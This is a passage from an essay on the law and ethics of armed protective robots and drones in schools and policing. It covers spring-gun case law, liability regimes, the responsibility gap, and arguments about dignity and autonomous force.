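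The Policing Project has proposed a moratorium that would bar police agencies from arming robots against people, using them in ways likely to injure someone, or threatening anyone with them. It argues that police in the United States lack effective oversight and have considerable protection from liability, and that too little research exists on how armed robots affect people. During the moratorium, a task force could study safety, public opinion and the rules that would be needed. The Policing Project also argues that supporters of armed robots would benefit from regulation, because one badly handled case could turn the public against even robots that only search for survivors.

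A separate clause of the proposal would forbid police robots from touching people or blocking their way without consent, except in search and rescue or to keep someone from a hazard. Under a strict reading, this could stop a robot from rolling between a victim and an attacker with a knife, which is one of the least harmful ways it could intervene. It would be better to let a robot shield a victim with its body, as long as it doesn't trap anyone.

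The moratorium also covers only policing agencies. A private company hired to defend a school could therefore use drones in ways the moratorium forbids for police. Force that police may not use should not become acceptable because the pilot works for a contractor, so a rule of this kind needs to apply to how the machine is used, whoever owns it.

So far, lawmakers have been quicker to provide money than rules. In May 2026, Louisiana's legislature was close to approving a measure similar to the grants in Florida and Georgia. That month, the U.S. House Appropriations Committee said schools should be able to spend some federal safety grants on American-made, non-lethal drones. A Texas bill described by DroneLife proposed letting schools use drones instead of the armed guards that state law requires. Replacing a guard would remove a person who could open doors and tell the pilots which armed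 man was the attacker. Voting for a grant gives the pilots some democratic backing, but it doesn't settle when a pilot in Austin may spray a pupil in Florida.

The pilot programs could at least supply some of the missing research. Chris Curran, an education policy researcher at the University of Florida, told Straight Arrow that he hoped to collect data from teachers, pupils and others on the drones' impact and what people think of them. Opinions matter in a school, but they can't show whether the system works. To test that, the states would have to pay for unannounced drills with crowds, closed doors and armed officers in plain clothes, have somebody other than the company run them, and publish how often the drone pilots chose the wrong person.

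## Who answers for force applied by a device

Even a system that does well in unannounced drills will sometimes hurt the wrong person, and somebody then has to answer for it. Courts faced an early version of this problem with *spring guns*, which fire when someone touches a wire or opens a door. A spring gun can't tell one person from another, so it only partly resembles a modern protective system, but the spring gun cases contain the most developed law on force that a device applies while its owner is away.

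### Spring guns in England

In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), a trespasser stepped on the wire of a spring gun in a wood where he knew there were guns. The English court held that he could not sue, as the Supreme Court of California recounted in *People v. Ceballos* (1974). The decision caused such a protest that Parliament reversed it seven years later and made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to inflict grievous bodily harm. The statute exempted guns set inside a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise to protect it.

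Section 31 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861 replaced that statute and is still in force. It covers spring guns, man-traps and any other "engine" calculated to kill or cause grievous bodily harm, and it keeps the night-time exception. In *R v Munks* (1964), the Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had rigged live electric wires at his house, because an engine had to be a mechanical contrivance. A pistol on a motorised mount would surely qualify, but an electric-shock device might not.

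A pepper gel nozzle probably falls outside section 31 because gel seldom causes such serious harm. But the Firearms Act 1968 prohibits anyone without special authority from possessing a weapon designed to discharge a noxious liquid. That includes pepper spray, so an English school could commit an offence just by owning the machine.

### The farmhouse in Iowa

The best-known American decision is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and wired its trigger to the bedroom door. Edward aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at his wife's suggestion. A month later Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door, and the shot tore away much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation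 and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the court upheld the verdict.

In Katko v. Briney, the court relied on the principle that an owner may not do through a device what he could not lawfully do in person. Briney could not have shot Katko for stealing jars, so he could not arrange for a gun to do it. According to a legal summary the court quoted, a warning sign would not have changed this, because an owner can't gain a right to maim people by announcing that he will. The court also listed earlier cases in which spring guns had hit people other than thieves, including a policeman who opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop.

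Justice Larson, the only dissenter, thought the jury should have had to decide whether Briney intended to injure anyone, since Briney had said he meant only to scare intruders. The point didn't help Briney much, because he had loaded the gun. It matters more for a device whose makers really intend something less than serious injury.

In *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, Meyerowitz (2019) returned to *Katko* because companies had begun selling robots that patrol by themselves. In one maker's demonstration video, two robots drive up to a hooded man who is looking through windows, and a drone follows him when he runs. Nothing he did would justify serious force under *Katko*, whether he was a burglar or an innocent neighbour.

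### The garage in San Anselmo

Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo, California. Someone stole tools from his home in March 1970, and in May he found the garage lock bent and pry marks on one of the doors. He mounted a loaded .22 pistol inside, aimed it at the middle of the doors, and wired it to one of them so that it would fire if the door opened a few inches.

Two days later, while Ceballos was out, two boys aged 15 and 16 came back to break in. Neither had a gun or a knife. The older boy, Stephen, removed the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door, and the bullet hit him in the face. He survived, and testified that he had wanted musical equipment to sell so he could repay a friend, though he wasn't sure he would have stolen anything. Ceballos told the police that he didn't have much and wanted to protect what he had. A jury convicted him of assault with a deadly weapon,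 and the judge put him on probation.

Under the principle from *Katko*, an owner may not do indirectly what he could not do directly. On appeal, Ceballos argued the reverse, that an owner may do indirectly anything he could do directly. Stephen was committing burglary, and Ceballos claimed he would have been entitled to shoot a burglar if he had been at home. Several American courts had accepted this reasoning, as had a respected summary of civil law, but the Supreme Court of California unanimously refused to adopt it in criminal cases.

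The court's first reason was that a trap gun gives no warning and threatens children, firefighters and police officers as well as burglars. Its second was that a person who is present may realise that deadly force isn't needed, whereas deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion". Its third came from the drafters of the Model Penal Code, who had objected that the rule gave people no workable standard of conduct because liability would depend on luck. Under the rule Ceballos proposed, he would be innocent if the next person to pull the door was a murderer and a criminal if it was a child looking for a ball, even though he had done exactly the same thing.

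The court added that the defendant would have lost even under the rule he proposed. Deadly force was permissible only against a crime that threatened death or serious injury, and this burglary threatened neither because nobody but the burglars was there. The sound of a crowbar might have frightened an owner at home, but the court said this made no difference because he might also have looked out and seen two unarmed boys.

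### What the American rules cover

Section 3.06(5) of the Model Penal Code deals with devices that protect property. It justifies using one only if three conditions hold:

- The device is not designed to cause death or serious bodily injury, and the user doesn't know it to create a substantial risk of either.
- Using that device against intruders is reasonable in the circumstances as the user believes them to be.
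- The device is of a kind that people customarily use for the purpose, or the user takes reasonable care to let likely intruders know about it.

Spikes on top of a wall would normally meet the conditions, but a trap gun fails the first one, even with a warning sign on the door.

Section 85 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the civil-law summary that Ceballos's argument resembled, is more permissive in one respect. The user of a deadly device owes no damages if the intrusion really was one that he could have met with the same force in person. But the official comment, which the Supreme Court of California quoted, says that a reasonable mistake does not excuse him. A householder who shoots a harmless drunk in the reasonable belief that he is a murderer may have a defence, but he has none if his device shoots the same drunk. The user therefore bears the risk that the scene is misleading,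 as a rescuer does under the alter-ego rule.

These authorities leave the school corridor case unsettled. Both American cases concerned property in empty buildings, and the Iowa court said it was not dealing with a man's right to protect his home and family. Section 3.06(5) does not apply to a device that protects people, and the Code's section on defence of others has no clause about devices. Its test is whether the person using force believed that he had to intervene. A head teacher who is asleep at home when the nozzle fires has no belief about the two boys, so a court would have to adapt the test or find that it doesn't fit.

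### Joh's objection to the comparison

Cooney and colleagues summarise Elizabeth Joh's *Private Security Robots, Artificial Intelligence, and Deadly Force* (2017) as arguing that courts should not treat future security robots like spring guns. These robots will still injure and kill people, she argues, but they will have some ability to tell a serious threat from an innocent mistake or a petty crime.

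She is right that this weakens the comparison, though how much depends on which of the California court's reasons is at issue. The lack of warning is easy to fix, since a machine can speak before it sprays. The danger to children and firefighters depends on how often the machine makes mistakes. A trap gun shoots every firefighter who opens the door, whereas a good machine might spray one in a thousand. That would be a large improvement, but somebody has to measure the rate, and no figures exist for school corridors.

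The court's remark about discretion is harder to answer. A person on the spot can notice something that nobody anticipated, such as a film crew behind the struggling boys. Software can respond to that only if its training or instructions happen to cover it. Mercy is harder still for a machine, if it means deciding to spare someone whom one would be entitled to hurt. A machine can follow a rule to use less force on small children, but any mercy came from the school when it wrote the rule. In a defence case, though, the victim bears the consequences of mercy towards the attacker, so a machine's lack of mercy matters less than it did in the garage.

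The objection about luck also holds, at least against a rule that judges the deployer by who was in front of the nozzle. Better software makes bad outcomes rarer, but the school still makes the same choice whether the outcome is good or bad. A court could avoid this problem by judging the school on what it knew, or should have known, about the machine's errors when it switched the machine on. That standard would be workable because a school can comply with it in advance.

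The spring-gun cases largely do not apply to a remotely operated machine, because an operator is watching and can decide not to use force. This is true only if the operator can see enough to make that decision. If the operator approves every alert within half a second, the machine is close to a spring gun.

### The deployer

Suppose a school's machine sprays gel at a boy who has just disarmed his attacker, and the gel injures the boy's eyes. The school is the obvious party to blame, since it chose the machine and put it in the corridor.

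A criminal charge would usually depend on the school's state of mind. Ceballos had intended the gun to shoot whoever opened the door, so his jury had little difficulty with this question. The school intended the machine to spray attackers, which doesn't mean it intended to hurt an innocent boy, so recklessness is the more likely charge. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. A school would be at serious risk of conviction if it switched the machine on after reading a test report showing that the software picked the wrong boy in one out of five struggles. If the boy died, English prosecutors could consider corporate manslaughter, which requires a gross breach of a duty of care in which senior management played a substantial part.

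A school that never asked for a test report was at worst negligent, and fewer crimes cover negligence. This seems to reward ignorance. The Code partly corrects for it by treating someone as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes it doesn't.

In a civil claim for negligence, the boy would have to show that the school failed to take reasonable care and that this caused his injury. American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), under which omitting a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a week of staged fights would cost $10,000 and reveal a bad setting that otherwise has a 30 per cent chance of causing a $50,000 injury. The expected loss is $15,000, so omitting the staged fights is negligent under the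 formula. The formula is only a guide, and a child's sight is hard to value in money, but the example shows why a school couldn't easily defend buying the machine without staging the fights.

The school's knowledge also grows with experience. Cooney and colleagues note that the legal scholar Ryan Calo asked whether the law might treat robots like animals, so that an owner would be responsible if his robot hurt people repeatedly. Under the traditional common-law rule, an owner who knows his dog is dangerous is liable for the harm it does, even if he wasn't careless. Copies of the same software in a hundred schools share the same faults, so one mistaken spraying should put all the schools on notice, but only if the supplier tells them about it.

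### The remote operator and her employer

When a person selects the target and presses the button, the law mostly treats the machine as her weapon. The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, says it generally makes no legal difference whether a police officer uses lethal force through a remotely controlled robot, a firearm or a fist. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues that people who control robots remotely are themselves acting, using the robots, but that a robot that made the final decision itself might be a novel case.

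The operator can therefore rely on the ordinary defence if she made a reasonable mistake, but an acquittal would not necessarily protect her from a civil claim. In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), the House of Lords allowed a family's civil claim to continue after a criminal court had acquitted the officer who shot dead their unarmed, naked relative during a raid on his flat. It held that someone who relies on a mistaken belief in a civil case must prove that the belief was both honest and reasonable, whereas English criminal law requires only an honest belief. An operator in England who sprayed the wrong boy after ignoring a shouted explanation might escape conviction and still be liable for damages.

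In practice her employer would pay, because employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The contract between the drone company and the school may determine which of them ultimately pays, but it does not bind the injured boy, who can sue either. Florida law would probably apply to a pilot in Austin who sprays a pupil in Florida, because the injury happens there.

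Employers may want to blame the operator for faults in the system. If her screen outlined the wrong boy in red and gave her two seconds to decide, investigators who stop at her button press will miss the main cause.

### Manufacturers and software suppliers

*Unauthorized Use of Force and Robotic Security Guards*, a blog post by Bigda, a law student, describes a 300-pound security robot that knocked over a toddler in a California shopping mall. Bigda blames the manufacturer because the robot malfunctioned, but finds it much harder to say who would be at fault if a robot used unnecessary force without malfunctioning. The second case is more likely in the corridor, since the nozzle, camera and software may all work to specification and still target the wrong boy.

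American law lets an injured person claim for a defect in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. A sensor fitted upside down at the factory is a manufacturing defect. For a design defect, most courts look for a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk. If the machine always sprays for three seconds, and a rival's machine stops as soon as the target drops the knife, the boy has a promising claim. A supplier that has tested its software only for finding weapons should warn schools that it has no evidence that the software can identify attackers. American courts have not settled whether software on its own is a product, so a company that sells only software may argue that the boy has to prove negligence.

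European Union Directive 2024/2853 counts software, including artificial intelligence, as a product. It replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules and applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took every care, and the maker of a defective component, such as the detection software, can be liable too. A company that keeps control of its product through updates also stays responsible for defects the updates introduce.

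A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning, the needs of its intended users, and whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so. That last factor makes a claim possible when a protective system does nothing during a stabbing. Cooney and colleagues imagine a victim suing the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner that kept cleaning during an attack and drowned out her calls for help. Her claim would be weaker under this provision because a vacuum cleaner's purpose is not to prevent such harm.

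Injured people often struggle to prove what went wrong inside complicated software. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely.

Even so, a mistaken spraying doesn't prove that the product was defective, since every detector makes some errors. The manufacturer might say that it disclosed a 2 per cent error rate and that the school accepted it. Disclosure can't bind a pupil who never agreed to anything, but it could affect how safe a court expects the machine to be. The school's own liability depends on national law, which often requires fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about artificial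 intelligence easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

### Police forces and official immunity

In England, the chief officer of a police force is liable for wrongs that constables commit in the course of their duties. A person injured by American police faces more obstacles. He can sue an individual officer in federal court for violating his constitutional rights, but the officer has *qualified immunity* unless the right was clearly established at the time. To decide this, courts usually look for an earlier case with similar facts. There is little case law on armed robots because the bombing in Dallas is the only deliberate killing of its kind, so the first officers who misuse such a weapon could be immune for lack of a similar case. The Supreme Court has said that an obvious violation needs no close precedent, which would help someone rammed by a drone after surrendering.

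A city or county does not have qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) it isn't liable merely because it employs the officer. The claimant must trace the violation to its policy or custom. This is often difficult when an officer fires in a panic. It may be easier with an autonomous machine, because somebody set the threshold for spraying in advance and it applies every time. The city could still reply that the threshold was a reasonable policy that failed once.

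The claimant must also show a seizure, which the Supreme Court defined in *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989) as a deliberate taking of control. The Court said that deliberately stopping someone can be a seizure even if the police have the wrong person. The boy the machine mistakes for an attacker could probably meet that test, but a pupil behind him caught by drifting gel might not, and would then have to rely on state negligence law. Many states limit negligence claims against public bodies, including public schools.

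It is less clear whether drone pilots who work for private companies have qualified immunity. The Supreme Court has refused it to guards at a privately run prison but granted it to a lawyer whom a city had hired for a single investigation. A state that pays a company to defend its schools should specify in the contract and in legislation whether the pilots are immune. Otherwise, the first injured pupil who sues may spend years in litigation over that question.

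Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, suggests strict liability for lethal errors by autonomous police devices, so that the victim's family would not have to prove that anyone was careless. He would also restrict deadly force more tightly the more autonomous a machine is. Both ideas are sensible, but there is no obvious reason to limit strict liability to deaths, since someone blinded by a machine's error has as good a claim to compensation as the family of someone killed by one.

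### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with a sufficiently autonomous weapon, there may be nobody it is fair to hold responsible. He was writing about war, which he thought could be just only if someone was answerable for each death. In his view, the programmers may have warned that the system would sometimes choose wrongly, and they can't foresee what it will do after it has learned from experience. The commander who sent it out did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. The machine can't be meaningfully punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons. Writers often call the problem he described the *responsibility gap*.

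Champagne and Tonkens replied in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. People already take responsibility for things they don't control, as when a minister resigns over a subordinate's mistake. In a school, the head or the governing board might sign a statement accepting responsibility before anyone switches the machine on. The boy's parents would then know whom to confront, and a person who expects to answer for the results is more likely to read the test report.

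One weakness of the proposal is that signing a form can commit a person to pay for harm but can't make her guilty of something she didn't do. Another is that powerful people may find someone junior to sign. Operators can reasonably accept responsibility for their own decisions, as Axon planned for its drone, but a fault in the aiming software is not their decision, and others are better placed to prevent it.

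Sparrow's argument depends on the machine's choices being unpredictable, so it is weaker against the machines a school might buy. Nobody can predict which boy the software will misjudge, but a school can estimate how often it will happen, and people can be responsible for choosing to accept that rate. A brewery that sends out a thousand lorries can't predict which one will hit a cyclist either, but people are still responsible for the lorries' brakes.

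Part of the gap remains even when everyone has been careful. Suppose the supplier published honest error rates, the school tested the machine thoroughly and chose a cautious setting, and the boy was sprayed anyway. There may be no one to blame, as with a rare side effect of a properly tested drug. Some people will find this harder to accept than a side effect, because the school wanted the machine to hurt somebody and it hurt the wrong person. Blame would not restore the boy's sight, though, and money might at least pay for treatment.

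Whoever deploys the device should compensate anyone it targets by mistake, even if no one was careless. A school that deploys a drone chooses the risk on behalf of pupils who have no say in it, and it can buy insurance. If the drone sprayed one innocent pupil every five years and the average compensation was $100,000, the school would pay $20,000 a year, about an eighth of what the drone service would cost a school the size of Deltona High. If a school couldn't afford the compensation, the drone would probably be hurting too many people.

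This rule would make a school pay for every mistaken spraying but only for careless failures to rescue, so the school would have a financial reason to set the machine cautiously. Some victims might lose protection, but caution is the right default in doubtful cases. The school could still recover what it paid from the manufacturer if the machine was defective.

### Records for an investigation

Few of these claims can succeed unless someone can reconstruct what happened. The Policing Project has proposed that a task force set criteria for accountability and transparency in robots that can use force. For a protective system, the criteria would need to cover at least the following records.

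| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Original video and sound from every nearby camera, starting well before the alert | Who drew the knife, who spoke, and whether anyone had surrendered |
| Times of each detection, message, command and release, from synchronised clocks | Whether a delay or a lost connection contributed |
| Software version, settings, and the name of whoever last changed them | Which decisions people made in advance, and who made them |
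| The software's scores for everyone in view, including people it did not select | How close it came to choosing someone else |
| What the operator saw and heard, and each button she pressed | Whether she had a real chance to notice the mistake |
| Every alert and cancellation, with its recipients | Whether a warning failed to reach someone who needed it |
| Direction, amount and duration of the force, with maintenance records | Whether the device did what the software or the operator ordered |
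| Test results, earlier false alarms, missed attacks and complaints | What the deployer and supplier knew beforehand |
| Contracts, authorisations and the supplier's warnings | Who had agreed to do what |
| Injuries, and the time at which help arrived | How much harm the force did, and whether aftercare made it worse |

The list should also apply when the machine did nothing. A school that records only sprayings will not know how many attacks the machine failed to respond to, or how often it nearly sprayed someone by mistake.

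Investigators should be able to rerun the same version of the software on the recorded images. They could then change one thing at a time, such as the colours of the boys' jackets, to see whether the machine still picks the same boy. Nobody can repeat a frightened caretaker's decision in this way. The test is impossible if the supplier has updated the software without keeping the old version, and less reliable if the images were compressed or the program's output varies between runs.

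The school and the supplier both have reasons to delete an embarrassing recording, so neither should be able to do so alone. Coşkun and colleagues required majority approval to open a recording, and the same rule could apply to deletion. Constant recording also burdens pupils who never fight, so the camera could overwrite ordinary footage after a short period. It could automatically lock footage from overwriting whenever the machine sends an alert, uses force or receives a report of an attack. The injured boy's family should receive a copy without having to sue for it.

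## The case against leaving the decision to a machine, and the replies

Even if a school tested its machine, insured against mistakes and kept every recording, some people would still say that it must not let the machine decide whom to spray. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations from 2010 to 2016, was among them. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he asks whether machines can choose targets as lawfully as people do, and whether they should be allowed to even if they can. Someone who objects only because the software makes too many errors would have to drop the objection once the software improved. Heyns thought fully autonomous weapons would be wrong even if they clearly outperformed people and saved many lives.

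### Judgement about particular people

Police may use serious force only against a threat. In a preliminary draft, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, Asaro (2016) argues that a threat involves an intention to do harm, which no camera can detect. Software may recognise a hammer, but the hammer is a weapon only if the person holding it means to hit someone. The same is true of a crutch, and a machine that counted crutches as weapons would treat some disabled people as always armed.

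Gestures are no easier to classify. At the trial of the Los Angeles officers who beat Rodney King in 1991, defence experts analysed the video frame by frame. They claimed that King's ankle movement while he was being struck on the ground showed that he meant to get up and fight. The designer of a police robot has to build in some theory of which movements are threatening, and Asaro points out that experts defended this one in court.

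In a 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly, Heyns argues that police have a much stronger legal duty than soldiers to consider the individual case, including what the person intends. The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary*, a study of autonomous weapons in human rights law, calls this a duty to "individuate" the use of force. A school that sets one threshold in August for every struggle until the following July seems to do the opposite.

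The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a more general version of the argument in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They hold that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules, because anyone who followed such a list mechanically would eventually meet a case where the rules give the wrong answer.

These arguments are weaker for defence of others than for most police work. A caretaker who sees one boy stabbing another doesn't know why, and the law doesn't require him to find out. A machine that responded only to attacks already under way could ignore a hand moving towards a pocket, the kind of case in which guesses about intention do the most damage. But it might still mistake a boy who has just disarmed his attacker for the aggressor.

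The point about rules has also lost some force since 2015. Much current software learns from examples, so it can take account of a uniform, a shout or a step backwards without anyone having written a rule about them, but its designers may not know which of these it relies on. A school could still compare the machine's choices with people's in staged struggles. Heyns accepts this kind of comparison. He thinks demanding perfect compliance with the law would be too strict, since people don't achieve it, and he suggests asking experts whether they can tell a machine's choices of target from a human's. He would still scrutinise the machine more closely than he would an average soldier.

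People may behave differently in front of a machine, which makes such tests harder to design. Human Rights Watch suggests that a person who doesn't know how to act towards a robot may show fear or anxiety, which the robot may then register as a threat. Asaro worries that software that predicts violence could provoke it. Actors who know that the nozzle is switched off will not reproduce either effect.

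Asaro also argues that a robot able to model a fight well enough to justify hitting someone would often be able to avoid hitting him, for instance by catching the weapon or moving the victim out of the way. If so, the more capable the robot, the less often its force is necessary, and the argument gets stronger as technology improves. It doesn't apply to a ceiling nozzle that can only spray, but it is a reason to ask why the school chose that device over one that could protect people without force.

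These objections count mainly against autonomous force by present systems, but also against supervised force if the operator can't check the machine's choice. With a remotely operated machine a person makes the judgement, although Heyns had doubts even then. According to UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, he said that remotely controlled systems "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as using minimum force and assisting those who need help. Proportionality is a more serious worry with guns than with gel. Spraying someone to stop a stabbing is proportionate on nearly any view, so once the machine has the right person, it has no difficult judgement about proportionality to make.

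### Machines without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Heyns, who disagreed with him about full autonomy, describes his argument fairly. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter or a civilian may shoot at once because he wants to survive. A robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired at it. Over many such encounters, risking robots in this way might save many civilians.

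Ric Simmons, an American law professor, is similarly hopeful about automated policing in *Terry in the Age of Automated Police Officers* (2020), which deals with stops and searches. An algorithm's grounds for suspicion are easier to audit than an officer's hunch. That is an advantage, but a mistaken use of force may injure or kill someone, which a mistaken stop rarely does.

Most of the benefit in Arkin's example comes from not having a human defender at the scene, and a remotely operated robot has that benefit too. An operator in Austin can let a drone be shot as easily as software can. Autonomy adds a benefit only where something other than fear for her own safety can distort the operator's judgement, such as tiredness, horror, or anger at a boy who has just stabbed a child. Those effects could be large, but nobody has compared operators with software on the same attacks, so it's impossible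 to say how much autonomy would help.

Obeying the law may also be too low a standard. Asaro says that a robot that perfectly followed most American police rules would be dangerous, because those rules permit force that international standards forbid, such as force used merely to make someone obey a lawful order. A machine would apply a bad rule every time, even when a decent officer would have chosen not to use force.

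### Dignity

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would violate human dignity however accurate they were. A machine is not alive, so it can't understand what a person loses by dying, and it selects its target by reducing him to data. On this view, a person who may be harmed is owed at least the attention of a being who understands what harm is.

Asaro compares this with a speed camera, which also treats people as objects. A driver who was rushing a woman in labour to hospital can explain himself afterwards and have the fine cancelled. But nobody can undo a death, and Asaro thinks compensation doesn't fully undo a lesser injury either.

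Heyns extended the objection to less-lethal force. In his report to the United Nations, he wrote that using unmanned systems against striking mine workers could easily seem "less than human treatment", even if the weapons were not meant to kill. He also dropped "lethal" from his term for autonomous weapons because the word left out most uses in policing. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter of a study published by Leiden University, makes an argument that depends little on how well the weapons perform. It accepts that they could comply with the rules for fighting a war, but argues that people must decide wherever complex values conflict, because anything less would violate human dignity.

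The obvious reply is that the boy on the floor has dignity too. If no person can act in time, a rule against the machine acting leaves him to be stabbed out of respect for his attacker, and this wrongs him if the school could have protected him. Heyns thought human rights law does not allow lives to be weighed against one another, so he would not have been moved by a claim that machines save more lives overall. But the victim's complaint doesn't depend on that claim. On most accounts of liability, a culpable attacker has lost his right not to be sprayed. The objector has to show that the attacker keeps a separate right not to be sprayed *by a machine*, and that this right matters more than the victim's life.

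An attacker might have a right not to have a machine decide to use force against him, just as a murderer keeps his right not to be tortured. But an automatic burst of gel that stops when the attacker drops his knife is far from torture. Unlike a weapon that selects people by their body heat or weight, it responds to what he is doing and gives him a way to end it.

The objection also assumes too much of human defenders. An officer who fires two seconds after coming round a corner has hardly thought about the value of a life. Human Rights Watch answers that people can and do respect one another's rights every day, and can understand the consequences when they fail, whereas a machine can do neither. That seems right, and it is a good reason to use a person when one is available, but it doesn't explain why a machine shouldn't protect the victim when no person can.

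The objection is more persuasive when applied to someone targeted by mistake, who has lost no rights. The school can tell him what the software registered and apologise for installing it, but not that somebody looked at him and made an honest mistake. Some people would care a great deal about that, while others would care only about how often such mistakes happened.

This argument is one of principle, so it applies to autonomous force now and will still apply however accurate the machines become. It is much stronger against killing than against using gel, and it carries almost no weight against a door that closes by itself. It applies to remotely operated machines only if distance is itself degrading, as Heyns suggested in the case of the miners.

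### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offer another argument that would hold even if the software were perfect. They imagine a racist whose country is invaded by a neighbour populated mostly by the ethnic group he hates, so he joins the army and kills as many enemy soldiers as he can. He obeys every law of war, but he kills out of hatred. Most of us would rather send a soldier with better motives, even if the same people would die. If so, it matters why someone kills as well as whom he kills. A machine doesn't kill out of hatred, but it doesn't kill for good reasons either, and in that respect it resembles a sociopath who kills on command and feels nothing.

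Thomson would reject the first step, since her example of Alfred, whose poison turns out to be a cure, suggests that motives don't affect what a person may do. A more ordinary explanation for distrusting the racist is that he may start killing prisoners when nobody is watching. The example of the racist rules this out, but the suspicion is hard to put aside.

Even if the argument succeeds, it only gives the school a reason to prefer a caretaker who wants to save the boy over a machine that wants nothing. When no caretaker is within reach, the choice is between rescue by the machine and no rescue, and few victims would refuse rescue because the machine had no motive.

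Driverless cars raise a similar difficulty for the argument. A car brakes for a child without any concern for her, and nobody minds. A defender can answer that the car isn't built to hurt anyone, whereas the nozzle is. That distinction is fair, but people gave the nozzle its purpose, and we can question their reasons. A governing board that wants to protect pupils has a better reason than one that wants to save a guard's wages.

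The argument covers only autonomous force, lethal or not. At most, it supports choosing a person over a machine when the person could do the job about as well.

### Force that is cheap and safe to use

After the bombing in Dallas, the ACLU said its biggest concern was that police would use armed robots too often. Robots make deadly force easier to apply and less risky for officers, and they will get cheaper. The organisation accepted that killing by remote control might be appropriate in extraordinary situations, and was worried mainly about routine police work. An officer who has to wrestle a man to the ground has a selfish reason to try talking first, which he no longer has if he can send a robot.

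An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, predicts that police will use defensive robots offensively unless the law prohibits it, and cites Dallas as proof that they already have.

Officers' safety could also reduce violence, if officers who are not in danger use force less often. Yana Welinder, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, expects that robots could help arrest armed suspects with non-deadly force. In *Policing Police Robots*, Joh likewise thinks that suspects may face less risk of injury if robots assist with arrests and searches.

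Both sides may be right, because they are talking about different quantities. Total harm depends on how much injury each use of force causes and how often people use force. If a machine halves the injury from each use but its owner resorts to force three times as often, total injury rises by half.

Some evidence suggests that a convenient weapon changes behaviour. In a randomised trial with the City of London Police, Ariel and colleagues (2019) found that officers used force 48 per cent more often on shifts when some of them openly carried Tasers. The officers were physically present, so the result may not predict what a distant operator would do. Still, the finding makes it unwise to assume that a milder weapon only replaces a harsher one.

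Unlike the arguments about dignity and reasons, this one applies fully to remotely operated machines. It may be strongest for gel, since hardly anyone would shoot a pupil for throwing a punch, but someone might well spray him. A school could respond by forbidding force in fights that involve no weapon or serious injury, and by publishing how often it uses the machine. But it may not keep to that rule after a bad term.

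### Copied errors and wider uses

Faulty software endangers every school that installs it, while a caretaker with poor judgement endangers only one. Suppose 1,000 schools use the same program, each has ten serious struggles a year, and the program picks the wrong person in one struggle out of 200. It would target about 50 innocent people a year.

A thousand caretakers with the same error rate would also target about 50. But the program's mistakes, unlike theirs, may all come from one fault, so the same sort of pupil could suffer nearly all of them. Human Rights Watch expects such errors to fall disproportionately on already marginalised groups. Attackers could also exploit that fault, because a trick that worked in one school would work in the other 999.

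A fault shared by many machines is also easier to repair. One update can correct it everywhere, whereas retraining a thousand caretakers takes years and works unevenly. But the supplier has to learn of the mistakes first, and the update needs testing because it can spread a new fault just as quickly. Shared faults are an objection to autonomous force, and to supervised force if operators tend to accept what the software proposes. The objection applies much less to remotely operated machines, though these may share faulty controls.

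It is harder to engineer a machine so that its use doesn't spread to minor disorder. Heyns's 2014 report to the United Nations lists machines whose makers already intended them for purposes other than stopping murder. A German company had developed a system that automatically released tear gas at people who ignored a warning and went further into a restricted area. A South African firm, Desert Wolf, was producing a drone to control unruly crowds, and Asaro says the firm marketed it to mining companies for use on striking workers.

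An expensive drone service may go unused for a decade, and someone will eventually suggest using it on fights, trespassers or pupils who won't leave a corridor to justify the expense. Asaro describes a possible feedback loop. If police send robots to the neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, the robots will record more incidents there, and police can use the new figures to justify sending more robots.

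A law or contract can limit how a machine is used, and a machine that stays locked until someone reports an attack is harder to misuse than one that is always armed. Neither measure stops a later government or school board from changing the rules. That risk applies to every machine that can use force, however good its software is and whoever triggers it.

### What the public accepts

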